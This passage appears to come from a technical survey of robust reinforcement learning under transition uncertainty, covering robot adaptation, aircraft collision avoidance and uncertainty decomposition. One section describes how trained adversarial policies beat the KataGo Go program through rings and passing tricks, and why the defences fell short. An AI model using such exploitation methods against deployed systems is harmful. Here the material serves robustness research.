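Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) optimized for the worst case in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*. They also trained a collection of models, but each update used whichever model predicted the lowest value for the given state and action. The worst case can therefore combine bad predictions from different models, as it can with a rectangular set. The method averaged 89.1 over 18 datasets, slightly above the 88.2 of the best earlier method in their comparison.

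When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly drawn one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1% to 32% on 17 of them and by 72% on the other. They conclude that robustness is essential to their results. But their policies have no memory, so the random version can't learn which model it is in. The experiment therefore compares the worst case with an average over models without learning, a weaker baseline than the Bayesian method. They also suggest that the scores reflect resilience to extreme changes in the transitions, but these benchmarks don't test such changes.

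Twelve datasets appear in both papers, apparently in the same versions, since the papers report identical scores on them for an older method. On these 12, the worst-case method averages 82.2 and the Bayesian method 80.1, although the Bayesian method scores higher on nine. Its average is lower mainly because of the narrow Hopper dataset, where it scored 54.2 and the worst-case method scored 109.4. Without that dataset, the Bayesian method averages 82.5 and the worst-case method 79.7. This evidence is too weak to show which method is better, especially as the two teams tuned their methods separately.

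*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) studies how the form of the worst case matters when data are scarce. Its uncertainty sets contain possible values of the actions in a state, instead of possible transition kernels. Suppose one estimate values going left at 10 and going right at 2, and another reverses these values. A common method takes the lowest value for each action separately, so it values both at 2. But choosing between them by a fair coin toss is worth 6 under either estimate. Chenreddy and Delage use sets that preserve this link between the actions' values.

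On a simulated moon landing with 1,000 logged transitions, the separate minimum scored 69 and a linked set scored 97, where 100 is the score of a reference policy. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98 and 104. On a small problem in which the agent has to swim up a river, their scores rose from 47 and 60 to 99 and 100. A good part of the harm from excessive caution may therefore come from crude uncertainty sets, and their crudeness matters less as data accumulate.

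But more data don't always help. In another of their examples, an operator decides when to replace a machine that is wearing out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a log covering many years contains little data on how a worn machine behaves.

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by trying the finished policies in the true environment, which someone who has only a log can't do. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. The published offline scores are therefore closer to what a method can achieve with good settings than to what a user should expect.

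### Upper bounds on the worst case

The experimenter chooses which kernels to test, and a different choice can make a seemingly robust policy look fragile. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) varied the mass and friction of simulated robots much more than earlier work had, because policies from ordinary training already withstood the smaller changes. The larger range leaves a method designed for robustness more room to improve on ordinary training, but the simulator does not determine which range is closer to the conditions a robot will meet.

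Learned opponents seem to avoid this problem, since they search for the worst disturbance themselves. But a search can miss. For any policy π and any trained opponent,

return of π against the trained opponent ≥ lowest return of π against any allowed opponent.

The measured return is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case (apart from sampling error), whereas a guarantee requires a lower bound. In the two-button game, suppose the trained opponent has only learned to wire the left button to the bad state every time. An agent that always presses right then earns 4.74, the highest possible return. A better opponent would wire the right button to the bad state instead, and the same agent would earn 0.

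The 2020 study found errors of this kind by swapping opponents. Each robot looked safe against its own opponent until the experimenters tested it against others. Training a new opponent against the frozen policy, as Pinto and colleagues did, is usually a harder test, because the new opponent can learn to exploit that policy's weaknesses. Repeating the training from many starting points and keeping the lowest return further tightens the upper bound on the worst-case return. However, the true worst case could still be lower by an unknown amount, and the bound covers only the pushes that the experimenter allowed.

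A failure is more conclusive. If an opponent finds a sequence of allowed pushes that makes the robot fall, the policy is not robust to those pushes in the simulator, no matter how many other tests it has passed.

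## Evidence from robots, Go programs and aircraft collision avoidance

Tests in a simulator can't show where the simulator is wrong, and an opponent trained for an experiment may be weak. Robots that have to work on real floors, Go programs that people are trying to beat, and an aircraft safety system designed for real traffic provide other kinds of evidence. The main uncertainty for the robots is physics that is mostly fixed but unknown. For the Go programs it is an opponent who chooses the next state, and for the aircraft system it is encounters that are mostly random.

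### A robot that estimates its floor and its load

The A1 is a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. It can sense its joints, its tilt and whether its feet touch the ground, but it has no sensor for friction or for the weight on its back. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught it to infer, while walking, what it needs to know about both.

The robot was trained in simulation in two stages. In the first, the walking policy received 17 numbers describing the physics: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. A small network compressed these into eight numbers, which the policy used as an extra input while learning to walk. A real robot doesn't have this information, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions.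 It could do this because a heavy load or a slippery floor changes how far the joints move in response to a given command. During this stage the robot walked using the network's estimates, which were poor at first, so the training data included many stumbles.

The eight numbers serve a similar purpose to the beliefs in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but they are a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. The walking policy was also trained with the correct numbers, so training did not reward it for testing the floor with a careful step.

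Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with 1,000 episodes for each of three training runs:

| Policy | Information about the physics | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True values | 76.2% |
| RMA | Estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Trained on varied physics | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimate of all 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA without its estimates | None | 52.1% |
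| Slow search for the eight numbers | 40,000 trial steps | 41.7% |

The third policy, labelled "robust", comes from ordinary domain randomization, with no worst case. Estimating the physics closes 80% of the gap between that policy and the expert. The eight numbers only have to lead to the right action. Estimating all 17 works less well, perhaps because different combinations of them can produce the same motion.

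The physics in this test had a 1% chance of being redrawn at every step, so a given floor and load lasted about one second on average. That suits a method with half a second of memory and puts the slow search at a severe disadvantage. The slow search might do much better with a load that stays the same all day.

On the real robot, RMA walked over foam and a mattress in every trial and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training in simulation had only included loads of up to 6 kg. Outdoors, it had no failures on sand or mud but succeeded in only 70% of trials on a hiking trail's stairs. When somebody threw a 5 kg bag onto its back, the robot sagged, then recovered its height after the estimates changed. On the oily sheet, the estimates stayed at their new level after the gait returned to normal, which suggests that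 they reflected the floor and not just the stumble.

This is better evidence about simulator error than any of the simulation results. The training simulator contained only rigid ground, so no setting of its friction or load could reproduce a mattress. The estimates presumably helped because sinking into foam affects the joints in some of the same ways as conditions in the simulator.

But the hardware tests left out the most interesting comparison, with the policy trained on varied physics, which was ten percentage points better in simulation than RMA without its estimates. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues ran only two alternatives on it indoors, the manufacturer's controller and RMA without its estimates. The indoor tests also had only about five trials per method, and five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Nobody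 in these tests was choosing the floor to make the robot fall, whereas an opponent could wait until the estimates had settled before pouring the oil.

### A robot hand with a memory

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the policy learn what to remember. They trained it entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered hand. Standard software computed which faces of the cube to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube.

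Their policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. They trained it with automatic domain randomization, which starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. The program regularly tests the policy with one parameter set to the edge of its current range. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly, so the physics becomes more varied as the policy improves.

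They first tried this on an easier task, turning a block to a requested orientation up to 50 times in a row. They gave two policies the same amount of training, one with manually chosen ranges and one with automatic ranges. In simulation, the first policy averaged 42.5 successes and the second 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. The simulation test used the manually chosen ranges, so it matched the first policy's training and did not predict its poor results on the real hand.

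Such results can go out of date quickly. An older policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in earlier work but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because the hardware had changed.

A full scramble of the cube took 43 successful moves. The best policy completed it in two trials out of ten and got at least halfway in six. Two out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the hand completed no full scrambles in ten trials.

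It is hard to say how much of this success came from the varied physics. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves, compared with 1.8 for the policy trained with hand-picked ranges, but the best policy had also trained for months at a larger scale. A policy trained with automatic ranges for the same amount of training as the hand-picked one averaged 3.8. The benefit of varied physics is clearer for the block.

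To test whether the agent was using its memory to learn about the physics, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When they wiped the memory after the tenth flip, the next flip was slow again and the times then recovered. The same happened when they kept the memory but redrew the physics. This is the pattern to expect from an agent that learns about a fixed kernel and has to start again when the kernel changes.

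Redrawing the physics caused more failures than wiping the memory. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was acting on what it had learned about the old physics, and that this was worse than having no knowledge of the physics at all. Selection may also have contributed, because the trials with the most difficult physics had often ended by the tenth flip, so a new draw would on average be harder than the physics it replaced. Akkaya and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the timings by counting only the trials that reached 50 flips.

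In another test, they disabled a random joint partway through. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy rose from about chance at first to over 80%. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

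All these memory tests took place in simulation. The experimenters also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several moves each time, but they didn't measure success rates. Their training also included disturbances that they call adversarial, but these came from networks with random weights, which vary the physics without learning to exploit the policy.

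### Beating a Go program without playing Go well

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, and the rules fully determine the result of every legal move. A player's only uncertainty about the next state is therefore what the opponent will do.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, where no opponent can do better than the value of the game. This might suggest that a very strong program would be close to unbeatable.

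Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query the copy's network in any position, and its search used this to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with older, weaker versions of KataGo to give the attacker a chance of winning early on.

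The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting already well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

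The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. A single rating can't represent these results, because it implies that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

Such a weakness can survive training if self-play rarely exposes it. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, and this happens in one self-play game in 10,000. Correcting the mistake would raise its average result by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position wins every game. KataGo's average strength reflected how well it played in the positions its usual opponents produced, and the attacker produced different ones.

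The attack also works when a human plays it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally a hopeless handicap. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it hadn't trained against.

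For simulated robots, the return against a trained opponent is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. In Go, the corresponding bound is already very low. A program that wins 2.7% of its games against one opponent can't guarantee a win rate above about 2.7% against all opponents.

### Defending against the last attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

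Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to alternate nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of it directly. Here is how newly trained attackers did against each:

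| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attackers still used rings, with differences in shape that a human would hardly notice. One found a new attack, which got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

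The defences increased the computing power needed to attack the program. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The program had also become good at beating the attackers it had already met, including the older ones. But the last attacker in the series needed only 26% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, and the separate one needed less than 5%.

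An attacker that never changes is like the permanent wiring in the two-button game, and the program can learn to beat it with little computing power. An attacker that retrains after every patch is like the opponent who rewires the buttons. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest having programs keep learning while attackers practise against them, so that attackers would no longer have a fixed program to train against.

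The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from them how well later networks would do. The tests also don't show that a robust Go program is impossible. Novices can learn to defend against rings after a short explanation, so resisting this attack doesn't require giving up much strength. The attackers also had an unusual advantage, since they could practise against an exact copy of their opponent as often as they liked. A person pushing a robot in a yard usually can't do that, though someone who buys the same model of robot could.

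### Optimising for ordinary encounters

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. It predicts the paths of the aircraft by assuming they fly in straight lines, then applies many hand-written rules. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The other pilot was descending as TCAS had advised. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that both aircraft were descending and reversing its advice to the second pilot.

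They describe its intended successor, ACAS X, which treats the problem as an MDP. The state includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and the model may need as many as ten million states. The transition kernel comes from a statistical model of how aircraft move. A near collision has a large cost, an alert has a small one, and reversing or strengthening an instruction adds further costs. A computer takes about ten minutes to work backwards from the moment of possible collision and store, for each state, the action with the lowest expected cost. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the stored action.

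This is an average under a known kernel, and the designers chose it deliberately. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) had rejected worst-case prediction in an earlier report, *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, because it can alert far too often. Suppose the penalty for a near collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, and an alert always prevents the near collision. A planner that minimizes the expected penalty then alerts if the chance of a near collision is above 1 in 10,000. A worst-case planner alerts whenever the other aircraft could turn into its path, which in busy airspace is much of the time.

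(They describe worst-case prediction as giving every trajectory equal probability. That would still be an average. If one trajectory in 1,000 led to a collision, it would put the risk at 0.1%, whereas a true worst case ignores how many trajectories are safe.)

Unnecessary alerts can also send an aircraft towards a third one, and pilots who get too many may stop obeying them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that repeated false alerts have led crews to switch their systems to modes that no longer tell them how to manoeuvre. A planner that assumes the worst about other aircraft could therefore make its own pilots less reliable, and a fixed uncertainty set for the pilots' responses would not capture this effect.

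Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran the optimised system and TCAS through the same millions of simulated encounters. The optimised system had fewer near collisions and fewer alerts. This is strong evidence that it does better on average, provided that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

They also tested what happens if the model is wrong. They kept the system fixed while changing the parameters of the simulated encounters, then optimised the system under different parameters while keeping the encounters fixed, and then tried encounters from a model with a different structure. Tests like these measure sensitivity to the errors that engineers think of including, so they don't cover a pilot who behaves in a way that none of the models allow.

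Early versions of the collision avoidance system assumed that pilots always respond to an alert in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that flights can be less safe when pilots respond differently. A system designed for prompt responses can wait longer before alerting, which avoids some unnecessary alerts but leaves a slow pilot too little time. They therefore model pilot responses as random. The objective is still an expected cost, but the expectation now includes pilots who respond late or not at all.

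### Proving that advice is safe

A proof can cover every trajectory that its assumptions allow, without assigning them probabilities. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) took this approach to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as a change of advice. Given precise assumptions about how the aircraft move, they identified the relative positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe.

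In a simplified example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will pass each other in 20 seconds. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft gains about 336 feet before they pass. A faster reaction or a stronger pull gains more, so as long as the other aircraft stays level, the advice is safe for every pilot who reacts within five seconds and pulls up at least that hard.

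But a pilot who takes 15 seconds to react gains only 86 feet in 20 seconds. If the other aircraft may also climb at 1,500 feet per minute, it can gain 500 feet in that time and undo the separation. These assumptions define the uncertainty set over which the proof gives a worst-case guarantee. Allowing the other pilot more freedom makes the guarantee apply more widely but shrinks the region in which any advice is provably safe.

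In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier version of this work, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared their theorem with the advice of the ACAS X version then under development and found cases in which the two disagreed. Such cases deserve investigation but are not necessarily programming errors. A system that minimises expected cost may accept a very unlikely collision course to avoid a large number of alerts, but advice can't be proved safe if even one permitted manoeuvre could make it unsafe. Whether to change the system then depends on how likely that manoeuvre is, which the proof doesn't establish. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later moved from hybrid systems to hybrid games, in which players with different aims make the choices, in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in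 ACAS X*.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Simulating millions of random encounters produces few near collisions if the system is good, and advice may fail a proof because of a manoeuvre that no pilot would make. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that occur in the simulator and are reasonably likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X.

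The tested system stays fixed. A second program learns, by reinforcement learning, to control everything random in the simulator, such as sensor errors and the behaviour of pilots. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator for ACAS X is so complicated that the program controls it indirectly, by choosing the seeds of its random number generators. The search looks for a run that

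maximises Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), subject to ending in a near collision.

The logarithm turns the probability of the whole run from a product into a sum of rewards, one for each step. Runs without a near collision get an infinite penalty, which even a high probability cannot offset.

Suppose that a near collision can happen in two ways. The pilot may ignore an instruction, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or an altitude reading may be badly wrong three times in a row, with an independent probability of 1 in 100 each time, or one in a million overall. A worst-case search could return either, because both end in a near collision. Adaptive stress testing also counts both as failures, however unlikely they are, but it returns the first because it ranks failures by probability rather than severity.

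This penalty on improbable events is closely related to the one in entropic risk. If an opponent changes the model to make a single run certain, the relative entropy of the changed model from the original is −log P(run), which is exactly the quantity the search is designed to keep small. As with entropic risk, events with zero probability under the model remain excluded.

The result is an example of a failure, which engineers can replay to see what went wrong. It doesn't show how often the system fails. If the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are nearly as likely, the total failure rate is close to 1%. It also doesn't describe a hostile pilot, who would choose the manoeuvre most likely to cause a collision even if ordinary pilots almost never fly it.

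RTCA, an American body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In January 2026, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* still described TCAS as the system in operation and ACAS X as the next generation. It will take a long time to confirm the simulation results for rare events from flight records. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a near collision requires about three million independent encounters with no near collisions.

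## Attempts to tell the kinds of uncertainty apart

The designers of ACAS X knew that pilots rarely try to collide, and the researchers who attacked KataGo knew that it faced an opponent, so both groups could use that knowledge to choose an objective. An engineer with a new robot may have little more than a log of its transitions, and she would like a program to work out from it how much of her uncertainty comes from randomness and how much from ignorance. Researchers have proposed many such programs, most of which rely on the same algebra.

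### Variance within models and between them

Suppose the engineer considers two models of her robot equally likely. In one, the robot fails a task with probability 0.1, and in the other with probability 0.5. Let Y be 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let M be the correct model. The law of total variance is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M]).

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their predictions. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variances within the two models are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The predictions 0.1 and 0.5 are each 0.2 away from their mean of 0.3, so the variance between them is 0.04. The total is 0.21, which is also 0.3 × 0.7. Researchers usually call the 0.17 aleatoric and the 0.04 epistemic.

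Many papers use entropy instead of variance, which makes the second term the mutual information between the outcome and the model. In this example the second term is 19% of the total by variance and 17% by entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the choice should depend on the decision being made. Variance is suitable when a single guess is scored by its squared error, and entropy is suitable when stated probabilities are scored logarithmically.

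The shares also depend on which outcome the engineer asks about. Take the earlier robot, whose chance of failing at each step is either 0% or 2% for the whole run. For failure at the next step, the variance between the models is 0.0001 out of a total of 0.0099, or 1%. For survival over 100 steps, it is 0.188 out of 0.246, or 77%. If she looked only at one-step predictions, she would conclude that her ignorance of the kernel hardly matters, although it causes most of her uncertainty about the run.

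In a model that counts past transitions, both parts have simple formulas. If the counts for a stride add up to N and the estimated chance of a slip is m, then

within = m(1 − m) × N/(N + 1) and between = m(1 − m)/(N + 1).

With 3 slips in 12 steps, the variance between models is 0.0144 out of a total of 0.1875. With 300 slips in 1,200 steps, it is 0.00016. This variance falls roughly as 1/n with the number of observations n, and its square root as 1/√n. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) uses this decline to guide exploration. The agent's reward consists mostly of the uncertainty itself where the agent knows little, and mostly of the estimated reward where it knows a lot. Ma and Lee prove that for a broad class of priors this agent learns at close to the best possible rate.

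However, the formula for the second part contains only m and N, so it shrinks as data accumulate even if the model is wrong. Suppose the wiring in the two-button game alternates every round, and a counting model tracks how often the left button is the right one. After 1,000 rounds it estimates a chance of ½, with a total variance of 0.25, of which only 0.00025 is between models. This measure classes nearly all the uncertainty as random, even though each outcome can be predicted from the previous round.

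### Estimates from neural networks and from logs

A neural network has no table of counts, so researchers usually train an ensemble of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the first part of the decomposition, and the variance of the means estimates the second. Researchers hope the networks will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Another method, dropout, takes less compute because it runs a single network several times with random parts switched off.

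Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such estimates behave as they should. An agent's estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains and be high in an environment unlike the training one. They added four methods for estimating uncertainty in the predicted return of each action to the DQN algorithm, and trained each with five random seeds on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft.

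Of the four methods, only an evidential network had an epistemic estimate that fell during training. The estimates from dropout, ensembles and deep kernel learning rose or did not settle. The evidential network measures how densely the training data cover the current state and uses this density much like a count. Charpentier and colleagues simulated an unfamiliar environment by replacing the states with random noise. The evidential network and deep kernel learning detected the noise well, while dropout and ensembles detected it poorly.

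They also compared two ways of exploring. In the first, the agent draws one plausible model, for instance by picking a network from the ensemble, and takes the action that looks best under it. In the second, it draws a random outcome for each action from the predicted noise and takes the action with the highest draw. For all three methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty, the first way worked much better, both in training and in disturbed versions of the tasks. So separating the two kinds can help an agent even if the size of the epistemic estimate is unreliable.

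States made of pure noise are a fairly easy test because they look nothing like the training data. Random changes to the agent's actions were the hardest disturbance in the study, and none of the methods comes with a guarantee for them. This matters for unknown transitions because a robot on an oily floor may pass through familiar states before it falls.

For small MDPs, one can calculate the two parts without training networks. In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) compute a posterior over transition kernels from a log. They draw many kernels from it and solve linear equations for the mean and variance of a policy's return under each one. The average of these variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. The split therefore applies to whole runs rather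 than single steps.

They tried this on a small grid with a goal and a cliff, where the agent is sometimes pushed down regardless of its action. The epistemic part shrank as the log grew, and the aleatoric part was larger when pushes were more likely, as they should. They then adapted an earlier method, which trains an ensemble on a single kernel estimated from the log. Its epistemic estimate was always small, even with a log of 25 transitions from a world that has 80. All the networks had learned from the same estimated kernel, so their disagreement reflected only incomplete training, not errors in the kernel.

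Valdettaro and Faisal also generated 250 random MDPs for each of ten log sizes and measured returns under the true kernels. With little data, a policy chosen for its average return over the posterior did better than one chosen by treating the estimated kernel as exact, but the difference became small as the data increased.

Valdettaro and Faisal's method depends heavily on the prior when data are scarce. They applied it to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, grouped into 752 states and 25 treatments. Their first prior allowed any state to follow any other. Under this prior, the program gave a high value to a treatment that had always gone badly, because doctors had tried it only a few times and the posterior still gave some probability to good outcomes that nobody had seen. They then switched to a prior that allowed only death and the next states recorded in the log, which changed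 both the estimated values and the recommended policy.

### Two alarms on a robot arm

Mistaking one kind of uncertainty for another does the most damage when a program acts on the mistake. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that has to lift a cube. They kept its trained policy fixed and added two alarms. The first goes off when the sensor readings look abnormal, and the program then averages five fresh readings. The second goes off when the arm's movements differ too much from the predictions of five networks trained on normal transitions, and the program then weakens the action by 30%.

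For comparison, a merged alarm applied both remedies whenever either alarm went off. Two further controllers applied one remedy at every step. Here are the success rates, in per cent, over 1,000 episodes per condition:

| Controller | Normal | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
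| Always weaken actions | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Merged alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate alarms | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With the heavy cube, the merged alarm scored 2.3 points lower than the plain policy, which has no alarm. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues explain that the alarm kept replacing accurate readings with resampled ones, which cancelled the benefit of the weaker actions. The merged alarm also lost to the plain policy with a cube 1.5 times as heavy and with two changes in friction, and the gap ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points over the four conditions. With 1,000 episodes, a single gap of 2.3 points could easily be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for all four losses. With noisy sensors or both problems, the merged alarm still beat the plain policy by about 15 points.

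The alarms distinguished the two problems fairly well. With noisy sensors, the first alarm went off on 85.2% of steps and the second on 1.8%. With the heavy cube, the second went off on 12.4% of steps and the first on 6.1%, close to its usual false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues use "aleatoric" for corrupted sensor readings, which don't change the transitions, and "epistemic" for changed physics. So their experiment doesn't test whether a program can tell random transitions from unknown ones, which an engineer needs to do when choosing an objective for the transitions. The second alarm also couldn't distinguish a heavy cube from a person holding the cube down, because both make the arm move differently from the prediction. The remedy for noisy sensors relied on the simulator's true state, which a real robot can't access.

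They support the separation by reporting a correlation of only 0.048 between their two signals. They measured this with a related method on 21,324 detections in pedestrian videos, so it is weak evidence about the arm.

### Is the distinction objective?

Some researchers doubt that there is a real distinction for these programs to find. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she doesn't. For example, the next gust in the yard is random to a robot that has only weather records. If the engineer installs a wind gauge upwind, part of the gust becomes predictable, although the wind hasn't changed.

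People who assess earthquake hazards and reactor safety face the same difficulty. A review of earthquake hazard analysis from the National Academies Press points out that epistemic uncertainty depends on which models analysts select, and questions how much decision-makers need to separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. A reactor safety report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, examines whether a study's conclusions hold when analysts relabel its uncertainties. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* concedes that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide. This is right for a single bet on the robot above, because the odds are the same whether its chance of failure is known to be 0.3 or is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5.

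Researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in incompatible ways. The blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists several definitions. Epistemic uncertainty may mean distance from the training examples, or whatever uncertainty remains after subtracting the aleatoric part. On another view, practitioners use the words only to tell colleagues which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, counts variability caused by a learner's own policy changes as aleatoric, although it also occurs in deterministic environments.

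Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities that researchers care about, and that the standard formulas only estimate the quantities people take them to measure. The robot with two possible failure rates shows the problem. Learning that the rate is 0.1 reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.09, while learning that it is 0.5 raises the variance to 0.25. The "epistemic" part is the average reduction, 0.04, but the actual change is either a fall of 0.12 or a rise of 0.04. In simple simulations where they knew the long-run answer, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the entropy version of this estimate could be far off when data were scarce.

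They add that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method and the way of collecting data. They would drop the two labels and specify these three things instead. They still see a use for the usual entropy measure, which helps to choose which data to collect next. They suggest it tracks what the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters better than it tracks the long-run fall in uncertainty.

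*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. None produced a pair of estimates that each tracked only its own kind of uncertainty. Classifying photographs is a different task from predicting transitions, but reinforcement learning borrows many of its estimators from this field.

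These are good reasons not to infer the kind of uncertainty from a formula. But an engineer choosing an objective can still ask whether the unknown quantity stays the same during the run, and whether the agent can observe enough to learn about it in time to use what it learns. The answer depends on the yard and the robot's sensors, not on how the uncertainty is labelled. The wind gauge changes the answer because it gives the agent new information.

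With a fleet, she can even test whether the unknown stays fixed. Suppose many robots each attempt the task ten times, and 30% of all attempts fail. If every attempt has an independent 0.3 chance of failure, the number of failures per robot has variance 10 × 0.21 = 2.1. If half the robots always have a chance of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, it is

10 × 0.17 + 10² × 0.04 = 5.7.

The second term grows with the square of the number of attempts because all of one robot's attempts share the same unknown failure rate. The engineer can't run this test with a single robot, because it has only one failure rate.

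### Fixed but out of reach

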